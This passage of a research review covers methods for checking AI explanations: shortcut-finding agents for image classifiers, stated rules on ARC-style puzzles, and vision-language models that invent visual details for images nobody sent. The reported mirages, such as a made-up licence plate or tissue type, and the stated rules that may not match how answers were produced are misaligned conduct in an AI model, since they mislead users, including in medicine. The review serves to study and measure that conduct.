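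SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and ended above all three at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. It came close to the score for the correct descriptions. The ten agents are the most informative comparison because they also had many attempts and a selection by score. SAIA's advantage over them suggests that revising a conclusion using the failed test images helps more than starting again.

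SAIA's advantage is smaller when GPT-4 judges the descriptions. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative; 50% would mean no difference. GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were equally good, so many of the comparisons may have been near-ties.

More rounds of experiments don't always help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates components of language models. Three members of the SAIA team took part in the work. The agent's explanations matched published ones about as well as those of a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The task is quite different from finding cues in images, but it also depends on forming and revising hypotheses.

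Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted cues each. Five gave a full score only if both cues were present, and the other five did so if either was. The table shows how many models of each kind had each outcome.

| Rule and agent | Found neither cue | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues needed: without self-reflection | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both cues needed: SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
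| Either cue enough: without self-reflection | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either cue enough: SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops after finding one cue, and so does badly when either of two cues is enough. That can explain only one of SAIA's four incomplete results, since SAIA found neither cue in the other three. Cues that are each enough on their own are also harder to detect. If a bench detector gives a full score to wooden benches and to benches on beaches, changing a beach bench from wood to metal has no effect. As with shape and texture, a test has to weaken both cues at once to show what they do. For this detector, SAIA's answer was traditional park benches in natural settings, presumably because such benches are often wooden.

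### Starting from a random object

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) considers a classifier available only through an online service that returns probabilities. SAIA also needs only scores, but it is given the category's name and starts from real photographs. UNBOX has neither and starts with the description "a picture of a random object", then searches for words whose images raise the probability of one chosen output.

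At each step t, an image generator draws the current description and the classifier returns a probability sₜ for the chosen output. UNBOX then calculates

Tₜ = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁, Iₜ = max(0, 0.01 − sₜ),

where s̄ₜ₋₁ is a running average of the earlier probabilities. T shows whether the description is improving, and I shows how far it still is from a probability of 1%. If the average is 0.002 and the new image gets 0.005, T is 0.003 and I is 0.005. A fixed table converts such values into a written instruction, for example to continue in the same direction with moderate changes. One language model uses the instruction to suggest changes, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words.

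The search ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the target category. At about 15 seconds a step, the full search takes just over four hours. UNBOX also takes individual words from the successful descriptions, scores them, and returns the five best.

These five words show that this generator's images of certain things raise the probability of the category. The increase may be small, because a description counts as successful once the probability reaches 1%. An even spread across 1,000 categories would give each one 0.1%.

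The words don't show how much the classifier relies on those things when the object itself is in view. For ResNet50's "snorkel" category, UNBOX found that water, waves and marine animals often raised the score. Measuring reliance would require comparing a snorkel in the sea with the same snorkel on a table, which UNBOX's search doesn't do. The words also can't identify a mechanism, because UNBOX works from outputs alone. Carnemolla and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as insight into the model's internal reasoning. They also support their examples of shortcuts with Grad-CAM heat maps, which someone with access only to the probabilities could not make.

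Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated the words by measuring how well each set of five matched the name of its category, for 30 ImageNet categories. UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, while random words scored 0.03. CLIP-Dissect, which uses the network's internals and a set of photographs, scored 0.77 and 0.27. UNBOX can evidently identify the subject of many categories without seeing their names. The same measure is much less useful for judging whether UNBOX has found a shortcut. The researchers reasonably note that a poor match may reflect a real bias in the classifier, but it could also be a mistake by UNBOX.

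Better evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird. UNBOX started from the phrase "a picture of a bird", and a vision-language model described the generated images that the classifier was confident about. The words that stood out included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. The researchers used such words to find training pictures in which the bird and background probably disagreed, then retrained a classifier to do well on them. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the correct combinations were given.

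The words were therefore useful for repairing the classifier. They are weaker evidence of how UNBOX found the shortcut, because an image generator often draws water around a water bird regardless of what the classifier responds to. Running the same search on a classifier trained on birds with unrelated backgrounds would show whether "water" still came up.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

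Both methods assume that the pictures differ as described. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is true for one demanding edit. They used the image editor InstructPix2Pix to change only the apparent sex of people in photographs. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three judged correct. This left 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from another.

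The editor also tended to remove makeup when it changed feminine features. Jung and colleagues tolerated this rather than discard pairs for that reason alone. An agent that used the same edit to test a classifier could easily mistake reliance on makeup for reliance on sex, and SAIA has no human reviewers to discard bad edits.

Even a precise edit can give misleading results if the starting image is synthetic. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) studied programs that rate how good an image looks. Changing the word for skin tone in an image generator's prompt also changes the composition, lighting and pose, so Xu altered only the lightness of the skin pixels. On 54 generated images, one program appeared to prefer darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211 between darkening and lightening. On 210 real faces, the same edit gave an asymmetry of +0.032, a much smaller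 effect in the opposite direction.

On the real faces, both lightening and darkening the skin lowered the program's ratings. Shifting the lightness of everything except the skin lowered them by a similar amount, so much of the drop came from the editing itself. These programs are not classifiers, but a classifier's score could fall for the same reason.

Developers of image editors have begun to measure such side effects. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, with questions about whether the edit preserved the other attributes.

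Li and colleagues tested SAIA with a faulty image generator. In half of the calls to the generator, they replaced the agent's description with an empty one, which produced pictures unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach, for instance by editing a real photograph. In another test, on a tie detector with a planted preference for men, they changed "a person" to "a man" in some descriptions and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right cue at every ratio of men to women, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

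These results are reassuring about obvious faults, but missing makeup is harder to notice than a picture of something unrelated. The gender test also used a cue the agent was likely to consider anyway.

### Cues that the agent doesn't think of

SAIA can test only the cues that its language model proposes, and its instructions suggest what kinds to propose. They list settings, demographic differences, technical properties such as lighting and angle, and chance correlations as possible biases. Their two examples of a finished answer are a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. White objects and beach settings are both among the benchmark's planted cues, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how SAIA would do with a kind of cue that its instructions don't suggest.

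Li and colleagues address the concern about narrow guessing by measuring how varied SAIA's hypotheses are. The average similarity between the hypotheses for a given model was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the correct descriptions of all 130 models, so the agent evidently doesn't keep rephrasing one idea. But varied hypotheses can still all miss the cue, and they acknowledge that the language model's expectations may limit which hypotheses it proposes. They think this probably explains why SAIA's descriptions scored lower on the models with reversed associations, although those scores also improved over the rounds.

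The reversed models also help show whether the agent found a cue by testing or merely guessed it. Haklay and colleagues warn that an agent can reproduce a known answer from memory or by an informed guess. SAIA's language model is unlikely to have memorised these purpose-built models, but "male wearer" is an easy guess for a suit detector. A useful further baseline would be to give a language model only the word "suit" and ask it to name the cue.

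UNBOX has a related limit because it searches through words. It failed on ImageNet's howler monkeys, which often appear among dense leaves with subtle patterns of texture and shape. Carnemolla and colleagues explain that such patterns are hard to describe, so changing the wording hardly affected the score.

### From planted cues to learned ones

Another network can recognise every planted cue in the SAIA benchmark from a short phrase or a fixed list of categories. Each cue is either present or absent, and its absence always reduces the score by the same proportion. A network trained on ordinary photographs may rely on many cues to different degrees, and some may have no name, like the scattered pixels from which classifiers can make highly confident predictions. One cue can also substitute for another. The benchmark comes closest to this with five models in which either of two cues is enough,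 and SAIA fully described only one of them.

Li and colleagues therefore also ran SAIA on two models that had learned their cues from data. One was CLIP, and the other was YOLOv8, which finds objects in street scenes and elsewhere. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and on the angle of view to detect bikers. The group then selected real photographs with and without each reported cue. These are the average scores with the cue and without it:

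| Model and category | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference has the same direction in all five rows, which supports SAIA's descriptions, but its size is not stable. On real photographs, it shrank for CLIP (from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses) and grew for YOLOv8 (from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians).

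The larger differences for YOLOv8 may not be due to the reported cues alone, because the group selected these photographs rather than editing them. For example, people on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Painting out the crosswalk under a pedestrian, with an edit to plain road as a control, would separate the crosswalk's effect from these other differences.

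## Rules that models state when they solve visual puzzles

SAIA has to infer a detector's strategy from test images because a detector returns only scores. A vision-language model can state a strategy in the same reply as its answer. Visual puzzles are convenient for checking these stated strategies because designers build each puzzle around a known rule.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which pair an input grid with its transformed version, and a test grid that the solver has to transform by the same rule. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, designed an easier set around 16 concepts, such as "count" and "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test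 grids. The researchers chose this design because a solver can get a single puzzle right by a strategy that doesn't rely on the concept, so success on many variations is better evidence that it has grasped the concept.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 480 test grids: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All three have since been superseded, and all generate a long intermediate text before they answer. Each model had to return the finished grid and the rule in words. The grids were given as tables of digits in the text version of the test, with one digit for each colour, and as pictures in the image version.

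The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three categories. An intended rule uses the abstraction the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but uses some other pattern, and an incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration. Four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

### Remove the top and bottom shapes

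In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the highest and lowest shapes, which is the rule Claude gave. When given the puzzle as text, Gemini produced a rule that sorts the shapes by number of cells, breaks ties by colour code, and removes the first two. o3's rule removes every shape of the smallest size. Beger and colleagues classified Gemini's rule as unintended and o3's as incorrect.

The invented grids below show how all three rules can look right at first.

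| Invented grid | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 3 cells, colour 2 | 6 cells, colour 5 | 3 cells, colour 4 | top, bottom | top, bottom | top, bottom |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 cells, colour 1 | 4 cells, colour 7 | 4 cells, colour 3 | top, bottom | top, bottom | top |
| Test grid | 5 cells, colour 6 | 3 cells, colour 2 | 4 cells, colour 1 | top, bottom | middle, bottom | middle |

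The second demonstration rules out o3's rule but not Gemini's. The middle and bottom shapes in this demonstration are the same size, and Gemini's rule removes the bottom one only because colour code 3 is lower than 7. The codes are arbitrary, so if the two were swapped, a person would see the same puzzle in different colours, but Gemini's rule would remove the middle shape. In the real puzzle, Gemini's answer to the test grid was wrong.

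An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colour codes and return the second-smallest code, or the only one if there was just one. This happened to give the right colour.

Beger and colleagues describe such cases using the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. Performance is what a solver visibly achieves, such as a score, and competence is the underlying ability that the score is supposed to measure. Claude's answer counts as a success on a puzzle about the concept "centre", although the rule Claude stated doesn't mention the centre.

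### Accuracy compared with intended rules

At medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the test grids right from text and 5.6% from images. When it could also write and run Python code, it got 75.6% and 29.2%. People, who saw pictures, got 73% on their first attempt. (The 91% that Moskvichev and colleagues' study is known for allowed three attempts.)

The table gives results at medium effort with Python. The first two columns are percentages of all 480 test grids, and the other three are percentages of the grids that the solver got right. The intended-rule totals for text combine figures that Beger and colleagues report separately for right and wrong grids.

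| Solver and input | Right grid | Intended rule | Right grids: intended rule | Right grids: unintended rule | Right grids: incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
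| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| People, images | 73 | unknown | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave the intended rule for only 57.3% of the test grids. Its accuracy therefore overestimates how often it found the intended abstraction by 18 points. For Gemini, the gap was 14 points.

Claude is an exception. About 19% of its correct grids came without the intended rule, but it also gave the intended rule with many wrong grids, so overall it gave the intended rule slightly more often than a correct grid. Some of those wrong grids may have been wrong only in format. In the run without Python, accepting other grid formats would have raised Claude's accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%.

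The comparison with people is less secure than the comparison between models. The 2023 study asked participants for their rule only after they had solved the grid, so the rules behind their wrong answers are unknown, and about 19% of the rules they did give could not be classified. Participants also saw colours where the models received digits, so they could not sort shapes by colour code. Beger and colleagues concede that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they worked from text, but reply that others had cited high scores on this same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

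They also tested the role of the digits without relying on stated rules. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "?" and gave the original ARC puzzles to a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its accuracy in two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. The model relies on the usual format. It is less clear whether it relies on the order of the colour codes, because a grid of punctuation marks may simply be harder for it to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would keep the format familiar, so any change in the answers would suggest that the model uses rules like Gemini's.

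### Misread pictures

With images, by contrast, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini found the rule for 23.5% of the test grids but got only 5.8% right. A grid counts as right only if every cell matches, so a model that misjudges the grid's width fails even if it states a correct rule, such as "remove the top and bottom shapes". Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as wrong grid sizes, misplaced shapes and confused colours, in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 because the model could use image-processing software to read the picture. Accuracy therefore understates how often the models found the intended rule, although they were indeed poor at solving the puzzles from pictures.

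In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) had already reported both kinds of mismatch in GPT-4V, an early vision-language model. It sometimes described the finished grid correctly but gave a wrong rule, and sometimes did the reverse. The researchers scored only the grids. On the 48 simplest test grids, GPT-4V got 25% right at best, compared with 69% for GPT-4 working from text.

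Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested the perceptual explanation more directly. They had GPT-4o describe each picture in a puzzle separately, so that it couldn't compare pictures, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. On a set of small grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 8% to 20%. They attribute the gain solely to better perception, but the descriptions also turn the puzzle into text, which may make the reasoning easier. Their other main result, that about 80% of failures began with a misread picture, comes from reading the models' written reasoning, so it depends on that reasoning being faithful.

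### Whether the rule produced the grid

Beger and colleagues similarly assume that the stated rules are evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. To support this assumption, they checked whether the grid in each answer matched its stated rule. When the puzzles were presented as text, the grid and rule matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 92.4% of Claude's and 94.5% of Gemini's, and the figures for images were similar. These percentages exclude answers with an unclear rule or an unusable grid.

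Such close agreement shows that the models don't usually attach an unrelated rule to their grids, but it doesn't show that the rule produced the grid. The requested format puts the rule before the grid, but the models generate intermediate text before both. A model could work out the grid in that text by one method and then produce a rule that fits it. The rule and grid would also agree if some earlier computation determined both.

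A match is also weaker evidence on puzzles where several rules give the same grid. If the first demonstration in the invented example were the test grid, all three rules would give the right answer, so a match would not help to identify the rule in use. A wrong grid is better evidence when it is exactly what an unusual rule would give. o3 probably produced many such grids, because 52% of its wrong grids from text came with an unintended rule and almost all of its grids matched their stated rules.

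Even a wrong grid may fit several rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that would produce wrong answers people had given to the original ARC puzzles. A language model proposed small edits to a program for the intended rule, and the researchers kept every edited program that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found such programs for about half of people's wrong answers, with a median of two different programs per grid. In one case, both programs replaced "the least common colour" with a fixed colour, but one also selected the shapes differently. The method worked about as often for wrong answers by two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

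The stated rule can also change from one run to the next. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids. The rule received the same classification in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the grids, although overall accuracy hardly changed. A statement such as "Gemini sorts the shapes by size" therefore describes at most one answer.

In *PotARCin*, three of the same researchers (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) later asked whether a model that can state a rule can also use it. They had five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) write the rule of each ARC puzzle as a program. In separate conversations, the models had to use the rule in other ways, for instance by judging whether a new pair of grids followed it. When the program was right on the puzzle's own examples, it agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers in the other tasks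 and with 21.1% of its incorrect ones.

The group takes the second figure as evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But much of the contrast follows from the definitions, since a perfect program would have to disagree with every incorrect judgement about its rule. The mistakes themselves are more informative. The models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids right but passed all five uses of the rule on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of these failures are ordinary variation between runs. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed in full, trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for trying a single task five times.

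### Ten test grids per puzzle

A larger number of test grids makes it harder for an unintended rule to pass unnoticed. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and reviewed them all by hand. In November 2026 they reported results for eight openly available models, all working from text:

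| Model | Test grids right (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 |

Two much smaller networks, VARC and TRM, which the group trained only on the new puzzles, reached 17.6% and 7.4%.

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It would have solved all ten for roughly 63% if it either had the right rule for a puzzle or didn't, and always applied it correctly, and for about 1% if its mistakes were spread at random over all the test grids. The actual figure lies between these, as expected from a mix of partly right rules and mistakes in applying rules. Mondorf and colleagues didn't collect stated rules, so their results can't distinguish between these two causes.

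The study recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity at the end of the third demonstration and measured how often the activity for one puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same label than to that for a puzzle with a different label. Chance is 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73% for operation labels, such as recolouring or moving a shape, and 65% for concept labels. The activity thus reflects what the puzzle does to the shapes more than the concept its designers had in mind. This is a correlation, and according to the study, nobody has yet changed the activity to see whether the answers change.

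### Describing the picture before solving the puzzle

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) provides newer evidence from image input, using 1,391 puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, some with abstract shapes and others with realistic images. Among models working without extra tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score on the realistic puzzles (78%) and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best on the abstract ones (71%). The older o3 scored 83% on the realistic puzzles and 50% on the abstract ones when it could run code to crop, enlarge and rotate the images. People scored 98% and 90%, respectively.

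For 209 of the realistic puzzles, the researchers prepared a checked description that covers the visible content without giving away the rule or the answer. A model had to describe the puzzle as if to someone who could not see it, reason about it and answer, all in one reply. GPT-5.2 graded the model's description as pass or fail by comparing it with the checked one, and agreed with human judges on 92.8% of the descriptions.

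Accuracy splits into two parts,

P(right) = P(pass) · P(right | pass) + P(fail) · P(right | fail),

so the published figures also determine how often a model was right after a failed description. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered 190 puzzles correctly. Of its 179 passed descriptions, 163 led to a right answer, which leaves 27 right answers among the 30 failed ones. The table gives all figures in percent.

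| Model | Right answers | Descriptions passed | Right after a pass | Right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |

The three older models usually answered incorrectly when their descriptions failed, but a failed description made almost no difference to the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a failed description may still have been good enough, and the numbers are small. But GPT-5.2 and the human judges disagreed on only about 13 of Claude's descriptions. Even if GPT-5.2 had wrongly failed all 13, Claude would still have answered correctly on at least 14 of the 17 puzzles with the remaining failed descriptions.

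The most likely explanation, which the researchers raise as a caveat, is that a model may use details of the image that it leaves out of its description. They add that a model may also start working on the puzzle before describing it. Even a correct description doesn't prove that the model relied on it to answer. For the strongest models, 9% to 12% of answers were wrong despite a correct description, and vision-language models can even describe images that nobody gave them.

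The researchers also gave the three older models the checked description along with the image. Because this changes the information available to the model, it is a better test of whether missing visual details caused the errors. LLaVA-1.6 gained 42 percentage points on puzzles that ask for the next item in a sequence, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 28. GPT-4o gained at most 6 points on any type of puzzle and still got 10% to 17% wrong. The test did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models whose own descriptions are the least useful for predicting whether they will answer correctly.

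## Written explanations by vision-language models

Most written explanations concern ordinary photographs, charts or medical scans, which, unlike visual puzzles, have no correct rule set in advance by a designer. To test these explanations, researchers change the input text, the image or the model's intermediate reasoning, and record whether the answer changes.

### Attributes with and without the category's name

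A model such as CLIP outputs matching scores rather than text. It converts the image and each category's text into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Menon and Vondrick proposed a way to get reasons from these scores. A language model lists attributes for each category, such as "red" and "has seeds" for a strawberry, and CLIP scores the image against phrases that combine the category's name with one attribute. The prediction is the category with the highest average score, and that category's attributes serve as the explanation.

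In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the attributes matter by removing the class names. The version of CLIP they used classified 59.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with class names and attributes, and 15.5% with attributes alone.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model scores a photograph of a camel at 0.31 with "camel, which has a hump" and 0.29 with "camel, which has long legs", an average of 0.30. Two similar phrases about cows average 0.23. Without the animal names, the camel attributes average 0.21 and the cow attributes 0.20. The answer is "camel" both times, but the lead falls from 0.07 to 0.01, so the names accounted for six-sevenths of it. "Because it has a hump" is true of the photograph and a plausible reason, but it describes very little of what decided the answer.

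Gare and colleagues blame the fact that the language model generates the attributes from the category's name alone, without using any images. It therefore lists "red" for strawberries even when the images to be classified are colourless line drawings. To fix this, they score a large pool of attributes against example images and keep the five best for each category. The table shows accuracy in percent.

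| Text that CLIP compares with the image | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 55.3 | 31.6 |
| Name, with attributes from a language model | 59.5 | 33.8 |
| Attributes from a language model, no name | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Five attributes chosen from the same pool, no name | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Five attributes chosen from a larger pool, no name | 23.8 | 14.4 |

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%, so even the language model's attributes carry some information about the image. With the whole larger pool and 16 example images per category, accuracy without names reached 45.5%, so CLIP can evidently classify many photographs by attributes alone. The gain from 55.3% to 59.5% is a better guide than the fall to 15.5% to how much the attributes contribute when the name is present. Even this gain may have little to do with what the attributes mean. Gare and colleagues cite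 an earlier finding by Roth and colleagues that random words help as much as real attributes when the name is present, apparently because averaging over many phrases helps regardless of what they say.

The strawberry argument also fits the sketch results less well than it first seems. Many of the language model's attributes must be wrong for line drawings, yet adding them to the names raised accuracy on sketches by about two points. If CLIP had relied heavily on the attributes, the wrong ones should have lowered accuracy more.

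### "Click to enlarge"

In Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, the descriptions came from a language model that learned by trial and error which texts CLIP and six similar models match most closely with a category's photographs. For a description d and photographs x₁ to xₙ, its reward was

R(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ τ cos(xᵢ, d) − β KL,

where τ and β are constants. The last term penalises drifting too far from the language model's original way of writing, which keeps the descriptions readable. The researchers tried all seven models on six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the learned descriptions gave better accuracy than a standard set of 80 phrases.

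They then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions from these 33 cases. In 26 cases, descriptions with no information about the category, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the category's name, accounted for nearly all or a considerable part of the gain. Many of the informative descriptions concerned things that a photograph can't show directly, such as the continent where a bird lives. CLIP classified flowers with 63.3% accuracy using the standard phrases, 66.9% using descriptions of visible attributes, 72.2% using uninformative descriptions, and 73.5% using descriptions of non-visual facts.

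CLIP can match a photograph to a phrase about a flower's continent only through something visible that goes with the phrase, and the descriptions usually still contained the flower's name, so these matches do not show that CLIP recognises flowers by their continent. A phrase may also help because it resembles the captions from which the model learned. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested this idea by adding "Click to enlarge", which has nothing to do with dogs, to an ordinary phrase about dog breeds. Accuracy rose slightly for SigLIP, one of the other models, from 77.2% to 78.2%, and fell slightly for CLIP, from 58.5% to 58.3%.

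### Images that nobody sent

Vision-language models can describe visual details of images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to circuit diagrams, and sent them to models with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. They call these descriptions mirages.

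The mirages included specific details, such as a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people, both from Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each with appropriate anatomical details. Adding an instruction common in such tests, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

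Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

The score makes no allowance for guessing. If a model gets 65% right on questions with five options, random guesses without the images would already give a mirage score of 20/65, or 31%. On yes-or-no questions the floor is much higher. Scores also differ considerably between models, as one can work out from the counts that Asadi and colleagues report for three of the benchmarks (all figures in percent):

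| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, microscopy | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1, medicine | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1, academic subjects | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, microscopy | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, medicine | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, academic subjects | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 |

The paper states that the text contributed more to every model's accuracy than the images did. Gemini 3 Pro's results for microscopy and medicine don't fit this. The images added 37 points to its text-only accuracy of 32% in microscopy, and 40 points to its text-only accuracy of 38% in medicine.

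The group also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from a benchmark about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The radiologists presumably had no such practice with the benchmark's wording, so the result shows how much can be inferred from the questions alone and is little evidence of skill with X-rays. But because the model had no access to the images, it made up every visual finding in its explanations, even when its answers were correct.

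Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On the academic benchmark, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. They suggest that the model works differently when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image, and then uses hidden patterns in the questions, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The warning also asked for a reason for the answer, and an instruction to guess may instead lead to less thorough reasoning. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions that it can answer without the image.

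### What a missing image can prove

The experiments show that a model can produce a convincing visual explanation without an image, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that the model used an image. A model may still use an image when it has one.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 without, for a mirage score of 75%. The first gets its answers from the image whenever there is one and otherwise uses the text. The second answers from the text whenever it can and uses the image only when it can't. Explanations that cite the image would be far more faithful for the first model, despite the identical scores. As with shape and texture, removing one source of information shows only whether the other is sufficient.

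Asadi and colleagues' data include evidence that models use images. The group removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With the images, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the 428 remaining academic questions right. It got only 15.4% of the 240 remaining microscopy questions right, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The text of those questions may have made one wrong option so attractive that the image seldom changed the answer.

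### Replacing the image or a part of it

Researchers can distinguish the two invented models by supplying an image that doesn't fit the question. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Anas Zafar and colleagues tested three versions of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of medical questions, using the right image, a different one or a blank one. The versions were the original, one trained further on medical text, and one trained further on medical images and text. This training rewarded only correct answers.

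The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but its answer changed only 39.8% of the time when the image changed, compared with 48.2% for the original model. All three versions often described what the image supposedly showed. When the version trained with images did so, 61% of its answers didn't depend on which image it received.

An unchanged answer is not always a fault, because two different scans may both show a normal liver. The results for the version trained on text are harder to justify, because it answered 65% of the questions about pathology slides correctly with the wrong slides and 56% with the correct ones.

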